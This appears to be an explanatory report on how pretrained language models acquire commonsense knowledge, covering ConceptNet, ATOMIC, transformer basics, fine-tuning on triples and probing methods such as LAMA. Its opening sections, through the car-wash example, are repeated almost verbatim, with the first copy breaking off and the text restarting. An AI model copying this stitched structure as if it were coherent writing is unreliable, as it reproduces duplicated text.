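# Commonsense knowledge in pretrained language models, and what fine-tuning on knowledge triples changes

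## What are commonsense knowledge, knowledge triples and pretrained language models?

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, events and people that most adults know and seldom state, such as that lemons are sour, that opening a door usually requires turning the knob first, and that a friend may be upset if you forget her birthday. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give computers this kind of knowledge since the late 1950s, because people use it to understand almost any sentence. Since about 2019, much of the work has concerned language models, which are programs that learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text. This report covers how many everyday facts such a model learns from text that mostly leaves them out, and what changes when researchers train it further on short, explicit statements of those facts.

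Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, use "common sense" to mean the millions of basic facts that nearly everyone knows about space, physical objects, time, social life and other people's minds, rather than good judgement. They explain that these facts are hard to find in text because writers assume readers already know them and leave them out. Most of them hold only by default. Falling off a bicycle usually hurts, but not always, and a person who hated their job may be glad to lose it.

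Encyclopedic questions usually have one correct answer, while commonsense questions can have several. The Eiffel Tower is in one city, but an apple can be red, green, yellow or a shade in between, though not transparent. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (Gupta, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) draws this contrast and explains how it affects testing. A tester can check a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower against a single word. But rice, meat and bread all correctly complete "People eat", so looking only at the model's top answer reveals little. Gupta and colleagues therefore had their models label whole statements true or false. Other researchers let the model write freely and pay people to judge the result.

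### Triples and the collections that hold them

Most of the experiments use facts in a fixed format, the triple, which splits a statement into a head, a relation and a tail. In the notation of *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016), the fact that a dog has a tail is written (dog, HasA, tail). The relation comes from a short fixed list, while the head and tail are ordinary words or phrases. Encyclopedic databases also use triples, but according to *A Survey of Knowledge-Intensive NLP with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), commonsense triples concern everyday things and often need short phrases for the head and tail, where encyclopedic triples use names. Triples that share a phrase link up into a network, so a large collection of them forms a commonsense knowledge graph.

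The oldest of the large collections is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Specialists wrote its contents by hand in a formal logical language, and by 2003 it held 1.6 million facts about some 118,000 concepts. The logic made careful deduction possible. It also made Cyc hard to apply to ordinary text, because someone or something first had to translate each sentence into the formal language and settle every ambiguity on the way. (That criticism comes from Liu and Singh, who were building a rival.)

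Their own project started from the observation that collecting knowledge even children have does not require specialists. In 2000 Singh opened a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where members of the public completed sentences such as "A knife is used for ...". More than 14,000 people contributed over 700,000 sentences, and software turned these into the first ConceptNet, with 1.6 million assertions. Raw counts like this overstate how much knowledge a collection holds, since about 1.25 million of those assertions were generic associations between concepts. Later versions grew mainly by absorbing other resources. ConceptNet 5.5 has 36 core relations and over 21 million links in many languages, of which 18.1 million come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Much of the Wiktionary material is information about words, such as the fact that "leaves" is a form of "leaf".

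*ATOMIC* covers what people want, feel and do around an event, which ConceptNet mostly lacked. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) collected about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other sources, and replaced the people in them with placeholders, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". They then asked crowdworkers about nine relations, including what X probably intended, what X needed to do beforehand and how Y would react. Up to three workers answered each question, each giving up to four answers, which produced 877,108 triples. Sap and colleagues paid people to write the triples rather than mining existing text because how often people write about a thing is a poor guide to how often it is true, a problem known as reporting bias.

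In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) combined ATOMIC with a selected part of ConceptNet and a large amount of new crowdsourced material. The resulting graph has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations of three kinds.

| Kind | Relations | Triples | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7 | about 208,000 | (bread, MadeUpOf, wheat) | Bread contains wheat. |
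| Event-centered | 7 | about 199,000 | (X runs out of steam, HinderedBy, drinks too much coffee) | Too much coffee can keep X from running out of steam. |
| Social | 9 | about 924,000 | (X runs out of steam, xWant, to get some energy) | After running out of steam, X will want to get some energy. |

So roughly seven triples in ten are still about social life. The ConceptNet portion is small. Hwang and colleagues classed 90% of the 3.4 million English triples in version 5.7 as taxonomy or information about words, and kept 172,000 after filtering. The two largest new relations cover what objects are good for and what might prevent an event.

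To estimate how many of the stored triples are true, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 at random from each graph and had three crowdworkers rate each triple as often true, sometimes true, far-fetched or nonsensical. They accepted a triple if a majority rated it often or sometimes true. The acceptance rate was 91.3% for ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% for the original ATOMIC and 88.6% for the commonsense part of ConceptNet, but only 41.7% for TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million triples that software had extracted from web text.

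These figures are useful for judging models, because later experiments grade model output in the same way. A model whose output reaches 90% is doing about as well as the human-written data. The figures are not exact measures of truth, because agreement among the raters was only moderate and some rejections reflect taste. Crowdworkers had supplied a few inventive uses for objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and raters tended to mark these as far-fetched.

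Coverage is the more serious limit. ATOMIC and ConceptNet each contain less than 1% of the other's triples, which suggests that each covers only a small part of commonsense knowledge. Hwang and colleagues concluded that no hand-built graph could cover every situation a program might encounter, and proposed also using triples to train language models.

### How a pretrained language model works

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for each word that could fill a given position in the text. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, has 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

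A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions: for every position it computes how relevant each other position is, and adds in a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. In "After her nap, Ana had more", this is how information about the nap can reach the end of the sentence, where the model has to predict "energy". The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and one leaves out some rescaling, a block does this:

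$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attention}_i(h_1, \dots, h_n), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of parameters and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from early blocks can remain at the end of the stack. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

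Pretraining sets the parameters, and it comes in two main forms. In next-word pretraining the model sees a text up to some point and has to predict what follows. Training nudges the parameters to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

a sum that is small when the model gave high probability to the words that actually came next. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, to earlier words. GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and today's chat assistants all started this way. In masked-word pretraining, which Google's BERT made popular in 2018, training hides about 15% of the tokens and the model has to restore them from the words on both sides. BART, a model of about 440 million parameters that matters for the work on triples, is a relative of BERT that learns to rebuild a whole damaged passage.

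Both forms of training reward a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. Models still learn facts this way, since learning that lemons are sour helps to predict sentences about lemons. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models of both types tend to give true sentences higher probability than false alternatives, and that their factual knowledge generally improves with size.

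Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters. To fine-tune on triples, researchers give the model a head and a relation, such as "take a nap" and "Causes", and train it to assign a higher probability to the tail, "have energy". The result is a knowledge model, which writes a tail for any head and relation a user supplies. COMET is the best-known family of these models. A fair test uses a head-disjoint split, in which no head from the test appears in the training data. Otherwise the model might only be repeating what it saw about the same head.

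Prompting does not change the model's parameters. In a zero-shot prompt, the tester writes the relation in plain English, such as "Taking a nap causes", and lets the model continue. A few-shot prompt puts some completed examples before the question to give the model a pattern to follow. "Few-shot" can also describe fine-tuning on a handful of examples, which does change the parameters, so a few-shot score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the examples were in the prompt or used for fine-tuning.

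### Encoding a fact and expressing it

A model that fails such a test may lack the fact, or its parameters may hold the fact in usable form but the question fails to bring it out. In the second case the model encodes the fact but does not express it, meaning state it when asked. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about what language models know to the ambiguity of the word "encode". A probe (a test of what a model has learned) measures expression directly if it works by asking questions, but encoding must always be inferred.

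A question that went around social media in February 2026 shows the gap. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a 100-metre version of this question when a tester varied the instructions around it.

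## What are commonsense knowledge, knowledge triples and pretrained language models?

Commonsense knowledge consists of facts about everyday objects, events and people that most adults know and seldom state. For example, lemons are sour, a person who wants to open a door usually has to turn the knob first, and a friend may be upset if you forget her birthday. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give computers this kind of knowledge since the late 1950s, because people rely on it to understand almost any sentence. Since about 2019, much of the work has concerned language models, which are programs that learn by predicting words in very large amounts of text. This report covers how many everyday facts these models learn from text that mostly leaves them out, and what changes when researchers train the models further on short, explicit statements of those facts.

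"Common sense" here refers to knowledge rather than good judgement. In *ConceptNet*, Liu and Singh (2004) use the term for the millions of basic facts that nearly everyone knows about space, physical objects, time, social life and other people's minds. They explain that text is an awkward source for these facts because writers assume readers already know them and leave them out. Most of these facts hold only by default. Falling off a bicycle usually hurts, but not always, and losing a job usually upsets people, but someone who hated the job may be glad to lose it.

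A commonsense question can have several correct answers, which makes it harder to check than a question about an encyclopedic fact. The Eiffel Tower is in one city, so a tester can check a model's answer against a single word. An apple can be red, green, yellow or a shade in between, though not transparent. Similarly, if the model has to complete "People eat", then rice, meat and bread are all correct, and a tester learns little from its top answer alone. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, and therefore gave their models whole statements to label true or false. Other researchers let the model write freely and pay people to judge the result.

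### Triples and the collections that hold them

Most of the experiments use facts in a fixed format, the triple, which splits a statement into a head, a relation and a tail. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) writes the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail). The relation comes from a short fixed list, while the head and tail are ordinary words or phrases. Encyclopedic databases also use triples, but according to *A Survey of Knowledge-Intensive NLP with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), commonsense triples concern everyday things and typically describe them in a short phrase. Triples that share a phrase are linked, so a large collection of commonsense triples forms a network called a commonsense knowledge graph.

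The oldest of the large collections is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Specialists wrote most of its contents by hand in a formal logical language, and by 2003 it held 1.6 million facts about some 118,000 concepts. The logic made careful deduction possible. It also made Cyc hard to apply to ordinary text, because someone or something first had to translate each sentence into the formal language and settle every ambiguity on the way. (That criticism comes from Liu and Singh, who were building a rival.)

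Their own project started from the observation that even children have this knowledge, so anyone could supply it. In 2000 Singh opened a website, Open Mind Common Sense, where members of the public completed sentences such as "The effect of eating food is ...". More than 14,000 people contributed over 700,000 sentences, and software turned these into ConceptNet, with 1.6 million assertions. Raw counts like this overstate how much commonsense knowledge a collection holds. About 1.25 million of those assertions, for example, were generic associations between concepts. Later versions grew mainly by absorbing other resources. ConceptNet 5.5 has 36 core relations and over 21 million links in many languages, but 18.1 million of the links come from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and many of those are facts about words, such as that "leaves" is a form of "leaf".

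*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) covers what people want, feel and do around an event, which ConceptNet mostly lacked. Sap and colleagues collected about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other sources, and replaced the people in them with placeholders, as in "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment". They then asked crowdworkers what X probably intended, what X needed to do beforehand, how Y would react, and so on, for nine relations in total. Up to three workers answered each question, each giving up to four answers, which produced 877,108 triples. Sap and colleagues paid people to write the triples rather than mining existing text because how often people write about a thing is a poor guide to how often it is true, a problem known as reporting bias.

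*(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) then combined ATOMIC with a selected part of ConceptNet and a large amount of new crowdsourced material. The resulting graph has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations of three kinds.

| Kind | Relations | Triples | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 7 | about 208,000 | (bread, MadeUpOf, wheat) | Bread contains wheat. |
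| Event-centered | 7 | about 199,000 | (X runs out of steam, HinderedBy, drinks too much coffee) | Too much coffee can keep X from running out of steam. |
| Social | 9 | about 924,000 | (X runs out of steam, xWant, to get some energy) | After running out of steam, X will want to get some energy. |

About 70% of the triples are still about social life. The ConceptNet portion is small, at 172,000 triples. Hwang and colleagues classed 90% of the 3.4 million English triples in ConceptNet 5.7 as taxonomy or information about words, and kept those 172,000 after filtering. The two largest new relations cover what objects can be used for and what might prevent an event.

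To estimate how many of the stored triples are true, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 at random from each graph and had three crowdworkers rate each one as often true, sometimes true, far-fetched or nonsensical. They accepted a triple if a majority rated it often or sometimes true. The acceptance rate was 91.3% for ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% for the original ATOMIC, 88.6% for the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and 41.7% for TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million triples that software had extracted from web text.

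Hwang and colleagues graded model output in the same way, so these figures are useful for comparison. A model that reaches 90% is doing about as well as the human-written data. The figures are inexact measures of truth, because the raters agreed only moderately and some of their rejections reflect taste. Crowdworkers had suggested some inventive uses for objects, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, and raters marked some of these as far-fetched.

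Coverage is the more serious limit. Less than 1% of the triples in ATOMIC appear in the commonsense part of ConceptNet, and vice versa, which suggests that each covers only a small part of commonsense knowledge. Hwang and colleagues argued that no hand-built graph would ever cover every situation a program might need to handle, and proposed also using triples to train language models.

### How a pretrained language model works

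A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each word that could fill a given position. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in several of these experiments, has 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions: for every position it computes how relevant the other positions are, and adds in a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. In "After her nap, Ana had more", this is how information about the nap can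 reach the end of the sentence, where the model has to predict "energy". The feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others. If $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and one leaves out some rescaling, a block does this:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attention}_i(h_1, \dots, h_n), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_i)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of parameters and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from early blocks can remain at the end of the stack. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

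Pretraining sets the parameters, and it comes in two main forms. In next-word pretraining the model receives a text up to some point and has to predict what follows. Training nudges the parameters to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

a sum that is small when the model gave high probability to the words that actually came next. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, to earlier words. GPT-2, its successor GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and nearly all of today's chat assistants started this way. In masked-word pretraining, which Google's BERT made popular in 2018, training hides about 15% of the tokens and the model has to restore them from the words on both sides. BART, a model of about 440 million parameters that matters for the work on triples, is a relative of BERT that learns to rebuild a whole damaged passage.

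Both forms of training reward a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it is true. Models still learn facts this way, because the fact that lemons are sour helps to predict sentences about lemons. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models of both types give facts higher probability than alternatives, and that their commonsense and factual knowledge generally improves with size.

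One way to use a pretrained model is to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples and so changing its parameters. With triples, the model receives a head and a relation, such as "take a nap" and "Causes", and training raises the probability of the tail, "have energy". The result is called a knowledge model, and it generates a tail for any head and relation a user supplies. COMET is the best-known family of these models. A demanding test uses a head-disjoint split, in which no head from the test appears in the training data. Otherwise the model might only be repeating training data about the same head.

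Prompting does not change a model's parameters. In a zero-shot prompt, the tester writes the relation in plain English, such as "Taking a nap causes", and lets the model continue. A few-shot prompt puts some completed examples before the question to give the model a pattern to follow. "Few-shot" can also describe fine-tuning on a handful of examples, which does change the parameters. A few-shot score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the examples were in the prompt or used for fine-tuning.

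### Encoding a fact and expressing it

A model may fail such a test because its parameters don't contain the fact, or because they hold it in usable form but the question doesn't elicit it. A model encodes a fact if its parameters hold it in usable form, and expresses the fact if it states it when asked. Hwang and colleagues asked whether language models already have commonsense knowledge, and found that the answer depends on whether "have" means encode or express. A probe is a test of what a model has learned. If it works by asking questions, it observes expression directly, but the tester has to infer encoding.

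A question that circulated on social media in February 2026 shows the gap. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a 100-metre version of the question under different instructions. With only a short reasoning template, the model recommended driving and mentioned that the car had to be there in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. With the template inside a much longer prompt, of the kind used in commercial products, it did neither in any of 20 trials. With a second long prompt, 6 of 20 answers recommended driving, 7 mentioned that the car had to be there, and only 2 did both. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so a missing fact cannot explain the failures.

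Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found something similar with impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They took answers from four models that flagged the problem but went along with the request anyway, then asked the models about the underlying fact without the task. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. This is a favourable sample, though, because a model that flags a problem has already shown that it encodes the relevant fact.

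*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures the distinction. It asks a model each question $q$ eight times and defines $g(q)$ as the share of gradable answers that are correct. A model encodes a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. In the paper's terms, the model knows the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions that vary the phrasing and direction (which band played its first gig at this club, or where did this band play its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% without writing out intermediate reasoning. All of these are encyclopedic facts with one right answer. The method does not transfer directly to common sense, because there is no single passage from which a model would have learned that naps restore energy.

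Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They found that models often switch between right and wrong answers when only the phrasing of a question changes, and often get at least one version right. Some of those right answers could be luck, since repeated guessing will eventually produce one. This is a reason to prefer a threshold like the one Calderon and colleagues use.

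A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that a model has recognised a hidden requirement, such as needing to take the car to the car wash to have it washed. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model may answer "drive" only because it favours driving, whatever the errand. They test for this by pairing each question with one where the requirement doesn't apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Across 100 such pairs, ten models wrongly chose the equivalent of driving in 12–39% of the trials where the requirement didn't apply, compared with about 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in nearly every trial where the requirement applied, but it also answered as though the requirement applied in 18% of the trials where it didn't.

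## What do probes find in a model trained only on text, and how far can they be trusted?

The best-known early probe of pretrained models is LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to test what models such as BERT know after pretraining, without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. They count a model as knowing a triple if it can fill in the missing tail of a sentence that expresses the triple. Much of the later research examines how this definition is too strict or too generous.

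### Filling in the blank

LAMA turns each triple into a sentence with a missing word. For ConceptNet triples, Petroni and colleagues picked an Open Mind Common Sense sentence containing both the head and the tail, and hid the tail, so (raven, CapableOf, fly) became "Ravens can ...". For encyclopedic relations, they wrote one template per relation by hand, such as "[head] was born in [tail]". The model then gives a probability to each of the roughly 21,000 words that all the tested models have in their vocabularies. It scores 1 for the triple if the hidden tail gets the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

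Precision at one, or P@1, is the average of these scores. LAMA takes the average within each relation first and then across relations, so that a relation with many triples does not dominate:

$$P@1 = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{1}{|T_r|}\sum_{(h,r,t)\in T_r} \mathbb{1}[\,t \text{ ranks first}\,]$$

Here $R$ is the set of relations, $T_r$ is the set of test triples for relation $r$, and the last term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Three of the published examples for BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters, show how the scoring works:

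| Sentence | Listed tail | Top three words, with approximate probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravens can ... | fly | fly 22%, fight 17%, kill 11% | 1 |
| Birds have ... | feathers | wings 17%, nests 5%, feathers 4% | 0 |
| Time is ... | finite | short 18%, passing 17%, precious 6% | 0 |

P@1 on these three is one in three, although most people would accept nearly all of the words in the table. LAMA does allow for other correct answers if they are in its data. If the data also contain (bird, HasA, wings), it removes "wings" from the ranking before looking for "feathers". BERT-large would still score 0 here unless the data also listed "nests".

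On the full test, BERT-large scored 19.2% on ConceptNet, while the older models in the comparison scored between 3.6% and 6.2%. The next table compares this result with scores on the encyclopedic parts of LAMA and with a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation.

| Part of LAMA | Content | Triples or questions | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Everyday facts, 16 relations | 11,458 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
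| T-REx | Wikidata facts, 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 5,527 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| SQuAD | Reworded reading-comprehension questions | 305 | not applicable | 17.4% |

BERT-large scores much higher on the Wikidata facts in T-REx than on the everyday facts in ConceptNet, partly because T-REx is easier to guess. A few answers are correct for a large share of its triples, so blind guessing gets 22%. BERT-large beats blind guessing by about 10 points on T-REx and about 14 on ConceptNet. Its T-REx scores also vary widely by relation type. It scored 74.5% on relations that pair each head with exactly one tail, such as "is the capital of", and 24.3% on relations where heads and tails can each have many partners. Most commonsense relations are of the second kind, so a ConceptNet score near 20% is roughly what one would expect from the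 format alone. Petroni and colleagues concluded that BERT-large retrieves commonsense and encyclopedic knowledge at a similar level, which seems fair.

Factual and commonsense knowledge respond differently to training. Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Entities as Experts*, trained models with BERT's design on Wikipedia but hid only mentions of particular entities, instead of random words. The smaller model scored 10.4% on ConceptNet, against 15.6% for the original BERT of that size, and the larger scored 12.4%, against 19.2%. A version with a separate memory for a million entities reached 37.4% on T-REx, better than either original BERT, but only 10.7% on ConceptNet. Févry and colleagues attribute the low ConceptNet scores to the choice of what to hide, since ConceptNet's answers are words like "fly", "cry" and "happy", which their models rarely had to predict. The training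 text may also have mattered, because the original BERT was trained on books as well as Wikipedia, and an encyclopedia probably contains little about everyday matters such as what makes people cry.

LAMA tests only triples whose tail is a single token. This excludes triples such as (take a nap, Causes, have energy) and much of ConceptNet and ATOMIC, so even a perfect LAMA score would cover only commonsense facts with single-token tails.

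### Scoring a whole triple

P@1 ignores everything below the top word. On T-REx, for example, the listed answer was among BERT-large's first ten words about 60% of the time. Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, avoid this problem by giving the model a complete triple and computing a score for how plausible it is:

$$\text{score}(h, r, t) = \log p(t \mid h, r) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

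The first term is the probability of the tail given the head and relation. The second is the probability of the same tail when the head is hidden too. The difference, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much the head raises the probability of the tail.

The subtraction matters because some words are probable in almost any sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the sentence "You are likely to find a ferret in the pet store", the model gives "pet store" a probability of 0.02 when "ferret" is visible and 0.001 when it is hidden. The score is $\log(0.02/0.001) \approx 3.0$. If "house" gets 0.05 with "ferret" visible and 0.04 with it hidden, its score is only $\log(0.05/0.04) \approx 0.2$. Ranking by raw probability would put "house" first, even though its probability barely depends on "ferret".

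Feldman and colleagues first turned each triple into a sentence. They generated many candidates from handwritten templates and grammar rules and kept the one to which a small GPT-2 model assigned the highest probability, choosing, for example, "a musician can play a musical instrument" over "musician can playing musical instrument". They then used BERT-large to compute the probabilities for the score. For a tail of several words, they hid all the words, restored the one to which BERT gave the highest probability, repeated this until no words were hidden, and multiplied the probabilities. They also put an adjustable weight on the first term of the score, and averaged the result with a matching score for predicting the head from the tail.

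Two tests gave opposite results. The first used 2,400 ConceptNet triples, half of them corrupted by replacing one element with a random one. Systems were scored by F1, which combines the share of accepted triples that are true with the share of true triples accepted. BERT-large scored 78.8, and the best of three systems trained on 100,000 ConceptNet triples scored 89.2. That advantage may be partly illusory, because earlier work showed that many of the test triples only rephrase training triples.

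The second test used triples that did not resemble ConceptNet's. Feldman and colleagues had each system score 3,000 triples that software had extracted from Wikipedia, and two people rated each system's top 100 on a scale from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (generally true). BERT-large, which had never trained on triples, did better on this test than the systems that had. Its choices averaged 3.00, where 3 means "sometimes true", while the trained systems averaged between 2.50 and 2.61.

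The lead is well outside the margin of error, but two things make it less secure. Feldman and colleagues chose the weight in their score by checking which value gave the best-rated top 100, so they tuned the method on the result they report, and the two raters often disagreed. Simply joining the parts of the triple, as in "ferret at location pet store", reached 2.95, so the careful sentences made almost no difference on this test. The result does suggest that BERT-large encodes a good deal more than its 19% on LAMA indicates. It also suggests that training on one collection of triples can teach a system patterns specific to that collection, which matters for any claim about what fine-tuning adds.

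### Synonyms and missing answers

LAMA marks some correct answers wrong because their form differs from the listed answer. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ...", BERT-large gives "dogs" a probability of about 74% and "dog" about 9%. The listed answer is "dog", so the score is 0. BERT-large also gets no credit for "Labour" as an Australian politician's party, because the listed spelling is "Labor".

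*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) is named after this problem and studies it in multiple-choice tests. Its main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote with the help of ConceptNet: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", and the others include "puddle" and "coffee cup". Testers usually count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. But the model spreads its probability over every possible string, not just the options, and most of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" can therefore be less probable than "puddle" even if the model strongly favours the idea of a bath.

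Their correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:". In logarithms, this is the same subtraction that Feldman and colleagues used on triples. It raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% for the largest GPT-3 model, and from 33.2% to 44.7% for one with 2.7 billion parameters. The models themselves were unchanged, so the usual scoring had understated their knowledge. On a set of easy school science questions, however, the correction lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

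A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that synonyms were the cause, though, and Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out how to check. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, they add up the probability the model gives to all the listed options and see what is left over. Competition between synonyms cannot have changed the model's choice if

$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x) \;<\; P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x),$$

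where $x$ is the question, $\ell$ runs over the options, $\hat{y}$ is the model's first choice and $y_2$ its second. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every bit of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that would bring "puddle" to 0.45, still short of 0.55.

Testers can easily remedy this by listing the options in the prompt. When the prompt also included two worked examples, models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on the options, and synonyms could have affected at most 5% of their choices. But listing the options sometimes lowered the accuracy of models trained only to predict the next word. Holtzman and colleagues were therefore right that raw probability can understate what a model knows, but synonyms explain only part of the errors, and models trained to follow instructions need the correction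 much less.

Adjusting probabilities does not help when the answer key is incomplete. BERT-large completes "Typing requires ..." with "patience", then "precision", but the listed answer is "speed". It completes "A pond is for ..." with "swimming", but the listed answer is "fish". ConceptNet is bound to lack some reasonable answers like these, and LAMA marks them wrong. Human raters and true-or-false questions avoid this problem, but a model with no knowledge can get half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing.

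### Wording and examples in the prompt

Petroni and colleagues knew that a different template could raise or lower a score. They chose one reasonable wording for each fact and argued that the result is a lower bound on what the model knows, because a better wording could only reveal more.

Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) supported this view in *How to Query Language Models?* by placing solved examples of the same relation before each LAMA question. On ConceptNet, ten examples with similar heads raised BERT-large from 19.5% to 22.0% and ALBERT, a more compact relative, from 21.2% to 26.5%. On T-REx, BERT-large improved far more, from 32.5% to 44.8%. Part of that gain has little to do with knowledge. The template "is affiliated with the ... religion" needs an adjective such as "Christian", but the answer key lists nouns such as "Christianity". Three examples, which show the expected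 form, added 67 points on that relation. Adolphs and colleagues concluded that models hold more factual and commonsense knowledge than earlier probes had suggested.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), instead attributes such gains mostly to the examples showing the model what type of answer to give. The researchers gave BERT-large ten examples per T-REx question and checked where the correct answer ranked among words of the right type, such as cities. If the examples helped the model recall the fact, the correct city should rise above the other cities. The correct answer's rank rose in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and did not change in the rest, so the examples gave the model almost no help in choosing among words of the right type.

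Both findings can be true. A model that encodes a fact will still fail if the prompt doesn't show what kind of answer is wanted, and adding an example lets it express what it encodes. But in the experiments of Adolphs and colleagues, the model could also copy the answer from the example. In one of their illustrations, BERT-large completes "Rodmarton is a ..." with "farmer", but after the example "Nantmor is a village", which contains the answer, it answers "village" with 75% probability. They excluded only the tested head from the examples, whereas Cao and colleagues made sure that no example contained the right tail. With a random example about an airport, BERT-large ranked "town" first and "village" second at about 15%, which is better evidence that it encodes something about Rodmarton.

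Cao and colleagues also dispute the lower-bound argument directly. Researchers had raised BERT-large's T-REx score from about 30% to 40% by searching for better templates, but some of the winning templates don't express the relation being tested. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplaces, but it happens to make BERT-large name the big cities that fill the answer key. A score obtained this way is not a lower bound on knowledge, because the template itself leads the model to the answers.

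To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%, but its answers hardly changed. Its five most frequent predictions for each relation still covered 52% of the questions, though the five most frequent correct answers now covered under 8%. Cao and colleagues also hid the head, leaving a question like "Someone was born in ...", and the model's predictions remained similar to those it made with the name included. Some of the fall may have occurred because a test with evenly spread answers includes more obscure places, which models have learned less about. Still, a good part of the original T-REx score was probably informed guessing.

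This criticism probably applies less to the ConceptNet score. Always giving the most common answer scores 4.8% there, so that strategy alone can't explain the 19%, and the sentences came from many contributors instead of one template per relation. Hiding the head and measuring how much the prediction changes would settle the question. The second term in Feldman and colleagues' score measures this change, which makes their method less vulnerable to the criticism.

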